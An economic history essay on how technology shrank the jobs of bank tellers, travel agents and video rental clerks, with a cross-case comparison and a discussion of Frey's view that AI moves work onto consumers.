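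Others repeated the example with fewer qualifications. Autor (2016) used tellers to show how machines can make the remaining human work more valuable. According to Oks, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, cited tellers in 2017 when he called himself a "denier" of technological job loss. The Brookings essay also presented tellers as workers who had survived automation, although it described how phones had made even a trip to the cash machine unnecessary.

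Oks quotes an interview with Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* in which Vice President J. D. Vance used the example. Asked about people's fear that AI would make them obsolete, Vance replied that the country has more tellers today than when the cash machine was created, and that they do more productive work. Oks says this is wrong and there are now far fewer tellers.

Vance's claim may be literally correct, but it is a misleading reason for reassurance. The Ford School puts the number of tellers in 1970 at just under 300,000, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 339,200 teller jobs in 2025. Total American employment roughly doubled over that period, however, and the number of tellers has fallen by about 40% since 2010. If the Bureau's projection is right, there will be about as many tellers in 2035 as in 1970.

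## Travel agents and online booking

Before the web, a traveller who wanted to compare flights could phone the airlines or ask a travel agent, who could see most airlines' flights on one screen. American employers had about 124,000 travel agents in 2000 and roughly 54,000 in 2025. Travellers began booking for themselves online, which is the usual explanation for the decline, but airlines also stopped paying agents to sell tickets. They first cut those payments before their websites took bookings.

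### What an agent sold

An agent's most valuable tool was a terminal linked to a computer reservation system. Airlines introduced these systems in the late 1960s so that their own staff could track and sell seats. The General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, explains in *Airline Ticketing* (2003) that travel agencies phoned the airlines' reservation offices until the airlines began offering them the systems in the mid-1970s. With a terminal, an agent could look up schedules and fares, reserve a seat and issue the ticket. Customers also came for advice on destinations and for help when their plans changed.

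This service seemed free because a ticket cost the same from an agent as from the airline, which paid the agent a commission out of the fare. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Recommendations Concerning Travel Agents* (2005) puts these commissions at 4 to 12% of the fare. Airlines generally found them cheaper than maintaining a large sales force. Many larger agencies also earned "overrides", bonuses for meeting an airline's sales targets. In 1995, agents booked close to 80% of US airlines' seats, according to Rein, Gelhausen and Hornick (2005).

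### Airlines stop paying

Travel agent commissions were the airlines' fourth-largest expense in the late 1990s, according to a summary of GAO's 1999 report *Effects of Changes in How Airline Tickets Are Sold*. By then the airlines had started to cut them. The National Commission to Ensure Consumer Information and Choice in the Airline Industry, which Congress set up to study the changes, listed the cuts in a chapter of its 2002 report, *The Travel Agency System Today*. The last two columns of the table below apply each commission rule to a domestic round trip.

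| From | Standard domestic commission | On a $400 ticket | On an $800 ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1990s | 10% | $40 | $80 |
| February 1995 | 10%, up to $50 | $40 | $50 |
| September 1997 | 8%, up to $50 | $32 | $50 |
| October 1999 | 5%, up to $50 | $20 | $40 |
| August 2001 | 5%, up to $20 | $20 | $20 |
| March 2002 | None | $0 | $0 |

Agents had little success resisting. Delta announced the first commission cap and lost no agency business. TWA followed, then went back to the old commission after settling an antitrust case. Its sales did not increase, and several months later it brought back the cap.

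Agencies began charging customers a fee. Fewer than 2.8% of agents charged one before 1995, but the inquiry expected 95% of agencies to do so on at least some airline tickets by 2002. A consultant to the inquiry found that customers put up with fees of up to $25 but expected strong resistance to $40 on a leisure ticket, the amount an agent had once earned on a $400 fare. The fee also made agents look expensive, because airlines did not add one to tickets they sold directly.

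### Travellers start booking for themselves

Airlines put information on their websites in 1995 and began taking bookings there a year later. Electronic tickets, also introduced in 1995, removed the need to mail paper tickets to customers. Online agencies such as Expedia and Travelocity were growing too, and in June 2001 the five largest US airlines launched their own, Orbitz.

Airlines had a strong reason to encourage online booking. In 2002, according to GAO, a booking through a traditional agent cost them an average of $30.66, compared with $19.43 through an online agency and $11.75 on their own sites. Airlines offered bonus miles for booking online and sold some fares only online. Agents told the inquiry that these fares could be hundreds of dollars lower than any fare on their screens. The inquiry concluded that savings on reservation-system fees, which averaged almost $11 a ticket,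 could not justify such differences, and that airlines were using the fares to draw customers away from agents.

Between 1999 and 2002, traditional agents' share of bookings fell from 67% to 46%, while the online share rose from 7% to 30%. These are GAO's averages for the airlines that supplied data. Sabre, which ran one of the reservation systems, gave the inquiry a lower estimate of about 15% for online sales.

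Little of the agents' work seems to have passed to airline clerks. The number of full-time reservation and ticket clerks fell from 174,000 in 2000 to 142,000 in 2003, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Software did part of the work, and travellers did the rest by searching for flights and typing in their own details.

### Technology, pricing and slumps

The commission figures help separate these causes. Agencies' total airline commissions fell by 28% between 1997 and 2000, from $6.64 billion to $4.8 billion. Ticket sales were still growing, so lower commission rates explain the entire fall. In 2001, a year of recession and the September 11 attacks, sales fell by 16% and commissions by 25%. At an unchanged rate, commissions would have fallen by only 16%, so lower sales account for about two-thirds of that year's loss. Some of those sales had probably moved to airline websites, in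 which case the slump itself accounts for less than two-thirds.

The number of travel agencies fell from a peak of 23,937 in 1994 to 18,425 at the end of 2001, then dropped another 10.6% in six months to 16,470. The travel slump after the September 11 attacks clearly sped up the closures. But *E-Commerce's Impact on the Travel Agency Industry* (2001), a study for the Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy, concluded soon after the attacks that the industry's fundamental trends had not changed. Employment supports that view, since there were fewer agents in 2007 than in 2002, even though people were flying again.

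The web's effect is much harder to separate from that of the airlines' pricing. The first commission cap came too early for online bookings to have forced it, and by 1999, when only 7% of bookings were online, airlines had already halved the standard commission rate. They were making record profits in the late 1990s, so financial distress does not explain those cuts. TWA's experience suggests that airlines made them because they had learned they could pay agents less without losing sales.

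The web gave airlines another way to reach customers, which made it less risky to abolish commissions altogether. The cuts then pushed more people online, because agents had to charge for a service that had seemed free. If airlines had kept paying agents 10% and offered them the same fares, some travellers would still have switched for convenience, but probably fewer and more slowly. Nobody can check this the way Feigenbaum and Gross did for the dial telephone, because the commission cuts applied across the whole country at once.

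Goldmanis, Hortacsu and colleagues (2010), in *E-Commerce and the Market Structure of Retail Industries*, start from the idea that expensive sellers survive partly because customers find it tedious to shop around. The web makes comparison easier, so customers should move to sellers with lower costs. They found the predicted shifts in market share among American travel agencies, bookshops and car dealers, but did not estimate how many travel agents lost their jobs.

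Congress had asked the inquiry whether travel agents' finances were declining, and the inquiry's members had "no doubt" that they were. They lacked good data on profits and inferred the decline mainly from the falling number of agencies. They also concluded that consumers had "benefited greatly" (Cox, *Everybody's Flying High*, 2002). They blamed the agents' problems on economic forces that regulation could not control (TravelMole, *Report rules out help for US agents*, 2002). They made modest proposals for agents, such as a box on the ticket for the agent's fee and better arbitration of billing disputes with airlines. The U.S. Department of Transportation decided in 2005 that it had no authority to impose either.

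### Jobs and pay since 2000

The employee counts below come from a Bureau of Labor Statistics survey of employers, published in its *2000 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates* and the editions for 2002, 2004, 2007 and 2021. For totals that include the self-employed, the table uses the Bureau's careers handbook, drawing on the current *Travel Agents* page, an older edition with figures for 2010, and a 2004 entry reprinted on the education site Edinformatics. The employee figures for 2010 and 2025 are the handbook totals minus the self-employed share.

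| Year | Employees | All jobs, including self-employed | Employees' median hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 124,030 | – | $12.09 |
| 2002 | 104,550 | – | – |
| 2004 | 90,500 | 103,000 | – |
| 2007 | 85,580 | – | – |
| 2010 | about 71,000 | 82,800 | $15.32 |
| 2021 | 37,190 | – | $21.06 |
| 2025 | about 54,000 | 61,500 | $24.11 |
| 2035 (projected) | – | 61,700 | – |

The number of employed travel agents fell by 27% between 2000 and 2004, or about 7.6% a year. By 2016 there were about half as many agents as in 2000, according to Fortune (2016), so most of the long decline came before the pandemic. The pandemic then cut employment to 37,190, but about 17,000 jobs had returned by 2025, a recovery unlike anything agents saw after 2001.

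Official forecasts for travel agents have changed repeatedly. In an older handbook, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that the number of agents would grow by 10% between 2010 and 2020, but it did not. Fortune's *This Startup Is Bringing Travel Agents Back From the Grave* (2016) reported a later projection of a 12% fall by 2024, and the careers site Vault reported another of a 26% fall through 2029. The Bureau now expects almost no change by 2035. It thinks people will still want advice on unusual trips and help with problems, although online resources, including AI tools, may limit demand.

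Travel agents' pay held up better than their employment. Their median hourly pay rose by 27% between 2000 and 2010, about as much as consumer prices. Between 2010 and 2021 it rose by 37%, while prices rose by about 23%, though part of that gain may reflect layoffs of lower-paid agents in the pandemic. From 2021 to 2025, as agencies hired again, pay rose by 14% and prices by about 19%. Over the 25 years, median pay rose by less than a tenth after inflation. At $50,160 a year in 2025, it was close to the median for all American workers.

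### Who stayed in business

Large agencies with business clients did best. In 2003, GAO reported that agencies with more than $50 million in annual air sales had almost doubled their total sales since 1995, while sales at agencies below $2 million had fallen by 32%. The larger group may include online agencies, so large traditional agencies probably grew less than that.

Business travellers often have complicated itineraries that change at short notice. Their employers also wanted someone to apply company travel rules, use negotiated fares and keep records. Many companies did not let staff book online even when it was cheaper, and less than 10% of corporate travel was booked that way.

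Large agencies had other sources of income. Airlines still paid overrides to agencies that sold a lot of tickets, and reservation systems competed for agencies' business by paying them for bookings. The average system's payments to agencies rose from $22.3 million in 1995 to $233.4 million in 2002. Small agencies often sold too few tickets to qualify and had to pay for reservation equipment that large ones got free.

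Many small agencies survived by specialising in cruises, hiking and cycling holidays, or particular regions. These trips have more parts to coordinate than a return flight, and they let agents earn money on products other than airline tickets. Newer agents also plan expensive, highly personal holidays. The Hustle's *Travel agents are back in business* describes agents who build trips around mahjong, pets or food allergies.

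Estimates of how many of these agents are self-employed vary widely. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts the share at 12%, slightly below the 14% it reported for 2004 and 2010, while the careers site MyFuture gives 31%. If the higher figure is more accurate, counts of employees leave out a large part of the occupation.

### Did the work become more skilled?

In Marketplace's *AI lessons from the telephone operators of the 1920s*, Vox journalist Dylan Matthews gave travel agents as an example of a job that shrinks but also evolves. The remaining work looks harder than booking a simple return flight. If Autor and Thompson's account of expertise is right, losing the easy bookings should have reduced travel agents' employment and raised their pay, as losing simpler tasks did for accounting clerks.

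The evidence for this is weak. Agents lost some skilled work too, because finding a good fare on a reservation system took training, and websites let almost anyone do it. Pay has risen only slightly in real terms. The Bureau of Labor Statistics listed the same typical requirements in 2010 and 2025, a high school diploma and moderate on-the-job training. A bachelor's degree is now the most common level of education among agents, according to Data USA's *Travel agents*, but without an earlier figure we can't tell whether this has changed. Newcomers can also still enter the field. At Fora, a company founded in 2021 that helps people set up as agents, 97% of agents are new to the work.

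### The agents who left

No study seems to have followed individual travel agents after they left the occupation. Attrition could in principle have accounted for the occupation's 7.6% annual decline in the early 2000s, but many agencies were closing. They voluntarily shut 1,988 offices in the first half of 2002, 32% more than a year earlier. Many agents must have lost their jobs this way, and some owners their businesses.

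Most of the travel agents who lost their jobs were probably women. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that the number of women working full time as travel agents fell from 79,000 in 2000 to 50,000 in 2003, although these annual estimates are erratic. Airline reservation work, an obvious alternative, was shrinking in the same years. The Bureau now lists event planners, information clerks, secretaries and tour guides as similar occupations. Only event planning pays more than being a travel agent, and it typically requires a bachelor's degree, so an agent without a degree who moved into a similar occupation today would probably take a pay cut. There are no figures on how many former agents moved into these occupations, retired early, or kept a few clients and worked from home.

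## Video rental clerks and streaming

American video rental businesses employed about 163,000 people in 2000 and fewer than 2,700 in 2024. No other industry listed in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Industries with employment decreases from 2000 to 2024* (2025) shrank as much. Video stores lost nearly all their customers, while travel agents kept some whose trips were hard to arrange. Half of the video rental jobs had gone by 2009, when discs still accounted for more than four-fifths of American spending on film rental. Streaming does not seem to explain those early losses, although it is the usual explanation for the stores' closure and the one given in Gizmodo's *2010*, a short entry on video store clerks.

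### Behind the counter

Video rental became a business because film studios charged up to $100 for a tape, more than most people would pay to watch a film at home. Unglesbee (2019), a retail reporter and former Blockbuster clerk, writes that the first store owners included plumbers, accountants and disc jockeys. Blockbuster opened its first store in 1985 and became the largest chain.

Another former Blockbuster clerk describes the opening shift in Retro-Daze's *The Video Store Clerk*. He cleaned up, straightened the shelves, set up the cash registers and checked the tapes returned overnight. Clerks also had to collect late fees, and Unglesbee recalls that customers who hated the fees often took their anger out on the clerks. Someone who had worked in another shop could have learned almost all of this quickly.

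Recommending films took more knowledge. Greenberg's *The Lost Civic Life of Movie Rental Stores* compares the clerk to a bartender, who knows the regulars and gets strangers talking. Customers expected clerks to be experts, and some wanted a good film they hadn't seen, as if the clerk knew which ones they had. Salon's *The clerk, RIP* reports that the actress Faye Dunaway asked the staff at Rocket Video in Los Angeles about foreign directors instead of taking a film course.

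Most rentals probably needed no such expertise. New releases made up more than 70% of rentals, according to *Netflix 2011*, a business school case study, and a customer who wants this week's big film doesn't need much advice. Blockbuster said it looked for staff who loved films and could recommend them, but this was in an announcement that it was hiring 4,000 temporary holiday workers.

### How fast the jobs went

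The table below shows employment, hours worked and inflation-adjusted output in video rental, with each set to 100 in 1999. The employment column compounds the annual percentage changes in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment for Real Estate and Rental and Leasing*. The hours and output columns use the Bureau's *Hours Worked for Real Estate and Rental and Leasing* and *Real Sectoral Output for Real Estate and Rental and Leasing*.

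| Year | Jobs | Hours | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 59 | 62 | 37 |
| 1999 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2004 | 89 | 104 | 123 |
| 2005 | 85 | 101 | 107 |
| 2009 | 50 | 45 | 71 |
| 2011 | 23 | 20 | 46 |
| 2014 | 10 | 9 | 29 |
| 2022 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 2025 | 1 | – | – |

Video rental employment rose by about 70% between 1987 and 1999, then fell by 15% over the next six years. By 2009 it had halved, by 2014 it was down 90%, and by 2025 it was down 99%. The largest annual drop was 38.6%, in 2011. Bank teller jobs, by comparison, fell by about 4% a year after 2014.

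The US video rental industry employed nearly 128,000 people in 2006 and 14,042 in 2015, according to Thoelcke's *Video Rental Is America's Most Quickly Dying Industry*. These figures cover all employees, including managers and head office staff, but not self-employed store owners.

Staff who kept their jobs also lost hours. Between 2005 and 2009, jobs fell by 42% and total hours by 56%, so the average job had about a quarter fewer hours.

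The video rental industry's output kept growing until 2004, five years after employment peaked. Over the next decade, output fell by 76% and hours worked fell by 91%. The industry used 20 million hours of labour in 2014, compared with about 57 million if each unit of output had needed as much labour as in 2004.

A likely reason is that the figures combine stores with vending machines. The official definition of the industry, reproduced in World Of Taxonomy's *532282 Video Tape and Disc Rental*, includes businesses that rent discs through machines. The industry therefore lost work because people rented fewer discs and rented a larger share of the rest without a clerk.

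### Cheap discs, the post and the kiosk

The rental stores' troubles began when studios introduced the DVD and sold new films at prices most people could afford. Walmart and Best Buy sold them at or below cost to bring in shoppers. A former Blockbuster franchise operator told Unglesbee that big retailers were selling old films for $5 while Blockbuster charged $4.50 to rent them.

DVDs were lighter than tapes and cheaper to post. Netflix, founded in 1997, used them to build a subscription service with no late fees. DVDs also made rental kiosks more practical, and Redbox put its machines in supermarkets, chemists and fast-food restaurants, places people already visited.

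The next table shows American spending on film rental, in millions of dollars. The figures come from market research in Blockbuster's *Form 10-K* for 2009, its annual report to investors.

| How people rented | 2008 | 2009 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discs and tapes from stores | 5,674 | 5,118 | −10% |
| Discs by post | 1,949 | 2,114 | +8% |
| Discs from kiosks | 486 | 917 | +89% |
| Single films on demand, by cable or online | 1,165 | 1,419 | +22% |
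| Subscription streaming | 200 | 265 | +33% |

Total spending on disc rental barely changed, so the stores were mostly losing business to other ways of renting the same discs. Disc rental revenue grew by 4% in 2009 while revenue at stores fell by a double-digit percentage, according to figures from the research firm Rentrak reported in *Redbox, Netflix growth make up for Blockbuster woes in 2009* (Fritz, 2010).

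The table understates streaming, because Netflix included it in the same subscription as discs. In the last quarter of 2009, 48% of Netflix's subscribers streamed something for more than 15 minutes, according to Netflix's *Annual Report for the fiscal year ended December 31, 2009*. Some of them may have kept subscribing mainly to stream. But Netflix reported that it was mailing about two million discs a day and expected discs to remain most subscribers' main way of watching for the foreseeable future.

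Stores' share of disc rentals then fell quickly. It was 45% in the first half of 2009, according to CSP Daily News' *Flix Kiosks Flexing Muscle, Finding Fans*. By the third quarter of 2010 it was 27%, compared with 31% for kiosks and 41% for subscription services, according to HotHardware's *NPD Group Finds More Rental Kiosks Being Used Compared To In-Store* (2011).

By 2011 people were giving up discs as well as stores. TV Technology's *Research shows changes in movie-rental market share* reports that disc rentals fell by 11% that year and that on-demand services accounted for 31% of paid film rentals. Streaming can therefore explain why the industry never recovered and kept shrinking almost to nothing, but not most of the losses before 2009.

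### Debt, leases and the recession

A store has to pay rent and staff the counter however few people come in, so a modest fall in sales can turn a small profit into a loss. When the owner closes the store, all of its jobs end at once. In September 2009, 18% of Blockbuster's stores were unprofitable and another 47% were only mildly profitable, according to the Los Angeles Times (2009). Blockbuster's sales at its existing American stores fell 15.6% that year, and the company lost $558 million, according to the Dallas Observer's *CEO Jim Keyes to Investors*.

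Blockbuster and its franchisees closed 572 American stores in 2009. The company's own stores employed ten people each on average. If franchised stores were similar, the closures eliminated about 5,700 jobs, more than a quarter of the roughly 20,000 that the industry lost that year.

Blockbuster also had debt that had little to do with technology. In 2004 it borrowed about $1 billion to pay a dividend when it separated from its parent company, Viacom. This left it with little money to invest and few options when repayments came due. It planned its 2010 bankruptcy partly to escape expensive leases, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Blockbuster tells Hollywood studios it's preparing for mid-September bankruptcy* (2010). After a poor holiday season it defaulted on its bankruptcy loan. The satellite television company Dish Network bought it and closed the last company-run stores in 2013. Movie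 Gallery, which owned the rival chain Hollywood Video, had closed in 2010. These two failures help explain why employment fell so steeply in 2011.

A debt analyst who covered Blockbuster told Unglesbee that the company would probably have survived much longer without its debt. The debt seems to have hastened Blockbuster's closure, but independent stores that had no dividend to pay Viacom closed too. Family Video still had about 550 stores in 2019 and had closed them by 2021.

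The recession that began in December 2007 also played a smaller part than competition. Employment had already fallen by about 10% in both 2006 and 2007, and it fell by at least 17% in every year from 2009 to 2016, long after the wider economy began to recover. Daniel Herbert, a film scholar who interviewed owners and clerks in small towns between 2009 and 2011, reached a similar conclusion. The University of Michigan's *The Last Video Store* describes the recession as part of the stores' problem, but competition from digital services and piracy as the biggest part.

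### A product that no longer needed a clerk

Machines took over some of the clerk's tasks. Kiosks could rent out discs, charge for extra days and accept returns. Coinstar told investors in its *Annual Report 2011* that its Redbox kiosks did the job of a traditional video store in less than ten square feet. Unglesbee jokes that a vending machine took his old job. By Bessen's definition, the kiosks were self-service, since customers did the rest of the work.

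Software also took over recommendations. Netflix had collected more than three billion film ratings from its subscribers by early 2010, and it compared each person's ratings with everyone else's to predict what that person would enjoy. About 70% of the discs it mailed in 2009 were films that had been out on DVD for more than 13 weeks, the older titles for which customers would most need a suggestion.

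Streaming removed the need for discs, and with it nearly every reason to employ a video rental clerk. It did this without automating the clerk's tasks, such as checking in and shelving discs, tidying the shop, or calming a customer who owed a $40 late fee. Bank tellers faced a similar problem when phones gave customers less reason to visit a branch.

Streaming replaced physical rentals, including those from kiosks that had already taken over clerks' work. Employment in video rental, including kiosk businesses, fell by 99% in the official figures, so the jobs of people who serviced the kiosks were not safe either.

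Someone who assessed the video rental clerk's job task by task in 2000 could have been right about every task and still failed to predict the coming job losses. Cleaning, shelving and talking to customers were hard for a machine to do, so the job might have seemed fairly secure.

### Jobs at Redbox and Netflix

The companies that replaced video stores needed far fewer workers. At the end of 2011, Coinstar had about 2,676 employees, including those who looked after its 20,200 coin-counting machines. Its Redbox kiosks handled 37% of American disc rentals that year. Blockbuster reported about 25,500 American employees in October 2010, and it had about 23% of disc rentals. For each percentage point of the market, Blockbuster employed about fifteen times as many people as Coinstar. The comparison is rough, partly because Blockbuster's staff also sold films and games.

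At the end of 2009, Netflix had 1,883 full-time employees and 2,197 part-time and temporary ones. Video rental had lost about 85,000 jobs over the previous decade. Even if former clerks had filled every job at Netflix, that would have replaced only about a twentieth of the jobs lost.

Most of the new jobs probably went to people who hadn't been video clerks. Redbox mainly needed technicians to service its kiosks, and Netflix needed software engineers. Clerks were better suited to packing discs in Netflix's shipping centres or answering customers' calls. But video stores had been in almost every town, and Netflix's main call centre was in Oregon.

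Streaming later created more jobs in film and television production. Netflix's *Made in America* says the company had 9,000 full-time American employees in 2024 and hired more than 140,000 cast and crew members between 2020 and 2024. The cast and crew figure covers five years of hiring, and film crews usually work on one production at a time, so it can't be compared directly with the number of permanent jobs in video stores. This work has not been secure. Employment in film and video production reached 289,000 in October 2022 and was about 100,000 lower by early 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Picture this*. Fortune reported that Netflix announced its biggest layoff in four years in October 2026.

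### Why the clerks did not protest

In 1799, cloth workers in the west of England wrote to a mill owner who had installed machinery, threatening to shoot him. Video clerks lost their jobs at least as quickly, but there was no comparable outcry. *Responding to Professional Disruption* (2024), a post on the economics blog Managerial Econ, suggests two reasons for the difference. The first is that people today are used to technology disrupting industries. The second is that clerks could find other work. Working at Blockbuster was so similar to working in other shops that the company could hire people easily and its clerks could leave easily.

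Economists would say that the supply of clerks to video stores was very elastic, or "flat" when drawn on a graph. If a store paid a little less than other shops, most of its clerks would leave. Suppose stores want 10% fewer workers at the current wage, and each 1% fall in pay would lead them to keep 0.5% more. Let s be the percentage of workers who leave the industry when its pay falls by 1%. Pay then has to fall by

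10 ÷ (s + 0.5) percent

before the number of workers matches the number of jobs. If s is 10, pay falls by about 1% and employment by 9.5%. If s is 0.5, because the workers have few alternatives, pay falls by 10% and employment by only 5%. On this account, video clerks were in the first position and the cloth workers in the second. Skills that transfer easily let an industry shrink very fast while doing little damage to its workers' pay.

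### Did the clerks really lose so little?

Managerial Econ offers no wage data, but Thoelcke reports that average annual pay in video rental rose by 52.8% between 2006 and 2015, to $22,191. That doesn't look like a collapse in pay, but the average excludes workers who had left the industry. It would also rise if stores let part-timers go first or if engineers became a larger share of the staff. By 2017 the industry's best-paid workers were software developers, according to Data USA's *Video tape & disk rental*.

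Pay may also have held up because it was already close to the legal minimum. Part-time workers in the industry averaged 21.6 hours a week and $9,131 a year in 2017. If they worked all year, that is about $8.10 an hour, not far above the federal minimum wage of $7.25. Employers can't cut pay below the minimum when demand falls, so they cut hours or jobs instead. If so, stable wages are poor evidence that clerks had good alternatives.

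The argument also depends on other shops hiring. Video rental lost about 65,000 jobs between 2008 and 2011, a tiny number next to the roughly 14 million jobs in American retail. In an ordinary year, other shops could probably have hired the clerks who lost their jobs. But unemployment was very high in those years, and bookshops and record shops were closing too. A clerk with the right skills for a supermarket job might still have waited months to get one.

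Part-time work probably limited the harm. In 2000 the industry's jobs averaged about 26 hours a week. Many clerks were students or people in their early twenties, like Unglesbee, who never expected to stay. When employment was falling by 10% a year, stores could have managed much of the decline by not replacing clerks who left. That was much less likely once employment was falling by 20 or 30% a year and whole chains were closing.

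Some clerks had made a career of video rental. *The Rise and Fall of an Independent Video Store* (The Billfold, 2013) is by a man who started as a clerk in 1999 and went on to open one store and manage another in Portland, Oregon. In 2011 he moved to Chicago, found no real video stores nearby, and left the field. Jeff Miller had helped run Rocket Video for a decade when its owners called him on Labor Day in 2011 to tell him it was over. Such workers could still use a cash register elsewhere, but few other employers would pay for their knowledge of films.

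Store owners had more to lose than their staff. The United States had nearly 30,000 video stores in 1989 and barely 6,000 by 2014, according to Flavorwire's *The Premature Death of the Video Store*. Owners had put their savings and often decades of work into businesses that nobody wanted to buy. The co-owner in WGBH's *Netflix Killed the Video Store* (2015) had opened his store in his thirties as a fallback in case his music career failed. When the store closed in 2015, he went back to playing the blues. In some ways, owners like him resemble the cloth workers of 1799 more than their clerks do, because they too had tied their livelihoods to one trade. The owners didn't riot either, which suggests that transferable skills are only part of the explanation.

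A lack of protest is weak evidence that the clerks lost little, because part-time workers scattered across thousands of stores would have found it hard to organise and had no obvious person to blame. No one seems to have tracked the clerks' later employment, as Feigenbaum and Gross did for telephone operators. The argument that the clerks' skills transferred to other jobs is plausible for young part-timers in a normal job market, but it remains untested.

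### Occupations with longer training

Even if the argument is right about clerks, it implies the opposite for people with long training and high pay. A clerk who earns $8 an hour and finds another shop job at $8 loses only the time spent looking. Someone who trained for years to earn $50 an hour could lose half their income if their best alternative pays $25. Such workers would accept a large pay cut before leaving, so falling demand would reduce their wages as well as their numbers. They would also have more reason to resist, as travel agencies did. The agencies had invested in equipment and training, and they fought the airlines in court and complained to a congressional inquiry.

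Expertise also didn't protect clerks when customers stopped renting from stores. Rocket Video had some of the most knowledgeable clerks in the country, and it closed within a year of Blockbuster's bankruptcy. Highly trained workers in other fields could lose their customers just as quickly if people found an alternative. The speed would depend on the customers and on any laws or contracts that kept them from switching, and video rental had very few such laws or contracts.

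Transferable skills could help video rental clerks only because Netflix and Redbox did not eliminate jobs in supermarkets and clothes shops. Similarly, the dial telephone left typing jobs open to people who would otherwise have become operators.

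## How the six cases compare

Video rental lost half its jobs within ten years of its peak, while accounting clerks had not lost half of theirs almost forty years after spreadsheets began to spread. The table below compares the six cases, using figures from the earlier sections. "Unknown" marks a gap in the records.

| Occupation | Technology | First use to peak employment | Peak to half of peak | What it took over | Main losers | Where the work went |
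|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone operators | Dial telephone (Bell System, 1919) | About 30 years | Unknown | Connecting local calls | Operators over 25 | Switches and callers |
| Typists | Word processor, then personal computer | Unknown; already falling in the 1970s | 10 to 29 years, counting from 1970 | Retyping, then typing as a separate job | Women, probably those without degrees most of all | Managers and other office staff |
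| Accounting clerks | Spreadsheet and accounting software (about 1980) | Perhaps 10 years | Not reached | Sums and copying entries | Probably would-be junior clerks | Software |
| Bank tellers | Cash machine (1969), then smartphone (2007) | About 40 years from the cash machine, 3 from the smartphone | 12 years for full-time tellers; not reached for all tellers | Handling cash, then visits to the branch | Mostly would-be tellers | Machines and customers |
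| Travel agents | Online booking (1996) | Unknown | About 16 years, counting from 2000 | Simple bookings | Small agencies and their staff | Websites and travellers |
| Video rental clerks | Discs by post and kiosk, then streaming (Netflix founded 1997) | 2 years | 10 years | Trips to the shop | Career clerks and store owners | Kiosks, the post and viewers |

Several of these durations are rough. The typist and travel agent figures start from the earliest years with usable data, and the true peaks may have come earlier. The video figures cover everyone in the industry. AT&T alone had more than 350,000 operators in the late 1940s, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 51,000 telephone operators nationwide in 1999, so the number must have halved sometime in between.

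### The delay before the decline

The number of operators and tellers kept growing for decades after the machines arrived. Slow adoption is common. Only 3% of American homes had electric lighting twenty years after Edison's light bulb, and factories had electrified only half their capacity by the early 1920s (Deming, Ong and Summers, *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, 2024). Automatic lifts existed by 1900, but Americans took another five decades to feel comfortable in them, according to Fox News.

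Travel agents and video clerks had much less time. One likely reason is that the new services could use existing equipment. Netflix sent discs by post, and travel websites reached people who already had a computer, but AT&T had to re-equip each city.

The length of the delay also depends on which machine is treated as the cause. Teller employment peaked about forty years after the first cash machine but only three years after the first iPhone. If smartphones caused most of the job losses, tellers had very little warning. Telephone operators are a similar case, because the dial took over local calls and later switches took over much of the long-distance work. Measuring from the first machine in a long series will nearly always give a long delay.

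### Where jobs fell fastest

Accounting clerk jobs declined most slowly, by about 1% a year. Employers kept the same accounts and the same department, and software did part of the work. Teller numbers also held up while customers still came to the branch, then fell by almost 4% a year once many stopped coming. Video rental employment fell by 38.6% in one year, as customers abandoned the shops and the chains went bankrupt.

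Jobs tended to disappear fastest when customers no longer needed the place where people did them. The dial telephone is an exception. Callers still wanted the same service from the same company, yet a city could lose most of its young operators overnight. A local operator did little besides connect calls, so she had very little work left once a machine did that. Typists also had little left to do once managers typed their own letters. Travel agents fall in between, because they kept customers with complicated trips.

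### Work that passed to the user

In five of the six cases, the person who wanted the service took over part of the work. Callers dialled, managers typed, bank customers photographed their cheques, travellers searched for flights, and film viewers picked a disc from a machine or a title from a menu. The exception is accounting, where software took over most of the work that clerks stopped doing.

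Typing differs from the other five cases because other employees took over the work. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is AI already shaking up labor market?*, the economist Lawrence Summers says that few people once used keyboards, but now everybody does, and there are "fewer people whose whole job is to use keyboards".

The Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey thinks AI will push this much further. In his *New York Times* essay *This Is Why You're Drowning in Busywork* (2026), he describes AI as a huge transfer of labour from workers to consumers and compares it to the washing machine. Nineteenth-century laundresses hauled water, boiled linen and scrubbed it by hand, and even families who cooked and sewed for themselves paid someone to do their washing. Laundresses lost their jobs when running water, electricity and the washing machine let those families do it at home.

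The customers did not necessarily save time either. Frey cites the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan, who found that housewives washed more often and to higher standards once they had a machine. Men gave up detachable collars, so the whole shirt needed washing, and children changed their clothes every day instead of every week.

Frey argues that AI extends self-service to work that once took years of training, such as law and medicine. He reports that about a quarter of Americans used AI to help file their taxes, and that by January 2026 more than 40 million people a day were asking ChatGPT about their health. One family used the chatbot Claude to find duplicate charges and coding errors in a hospital bill, and cut it from $195,000 to under $33,000.

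He sees two main drawbacks. First, a chatbot answers the question someone asks, while a good accountant also points out deductions the client has never heard of. Second, people notice the fee they saved but rarely count the time they spent doing the work themselves. Official statistics don't count that time either, so when a company gets its customers to do a task, its output per paid hour rises even if the task takes just as long as before.

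In a later column for the *Financial Times*, summarised by AI Directory, Frey proposes asking "Can the customer do without this job?" instead of "Can a machine do this job?" His question works much better for video clerks, whose tasks were hard to automate but whose customers stopped needing the shop.

The earlier cases support Frey's account that work moves to customers, but give less support to his view that it becomes a burden. Dialling a number took callers slightly less time than asking an operator for it, and streaming a film is easier than driving to a shop and back, but booking a holiday online probably takes more of the traveller's time than phoning an agent did. Self-service sometimes reduces the work it shifts to customers, so they benefit as well as the company.

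Frey's figures on AI also show that people use it, not that it displaces workers. Many people who ask a chatbot about a symptom would never have paid a doctor to answer the question, and the family with the hospital bill might not have hired a billing expert. Frey himself says AI gives people access to help they couldn't otherwise get. In his essay's opening example, he followed ChatGPT's advice on trapping a rat in his garden instead of calling an exterminator, but the trap didn't catch it. To show that self-service is displacing accountants or doctors, he would need evidence that people are paying for fewer hours of their work.

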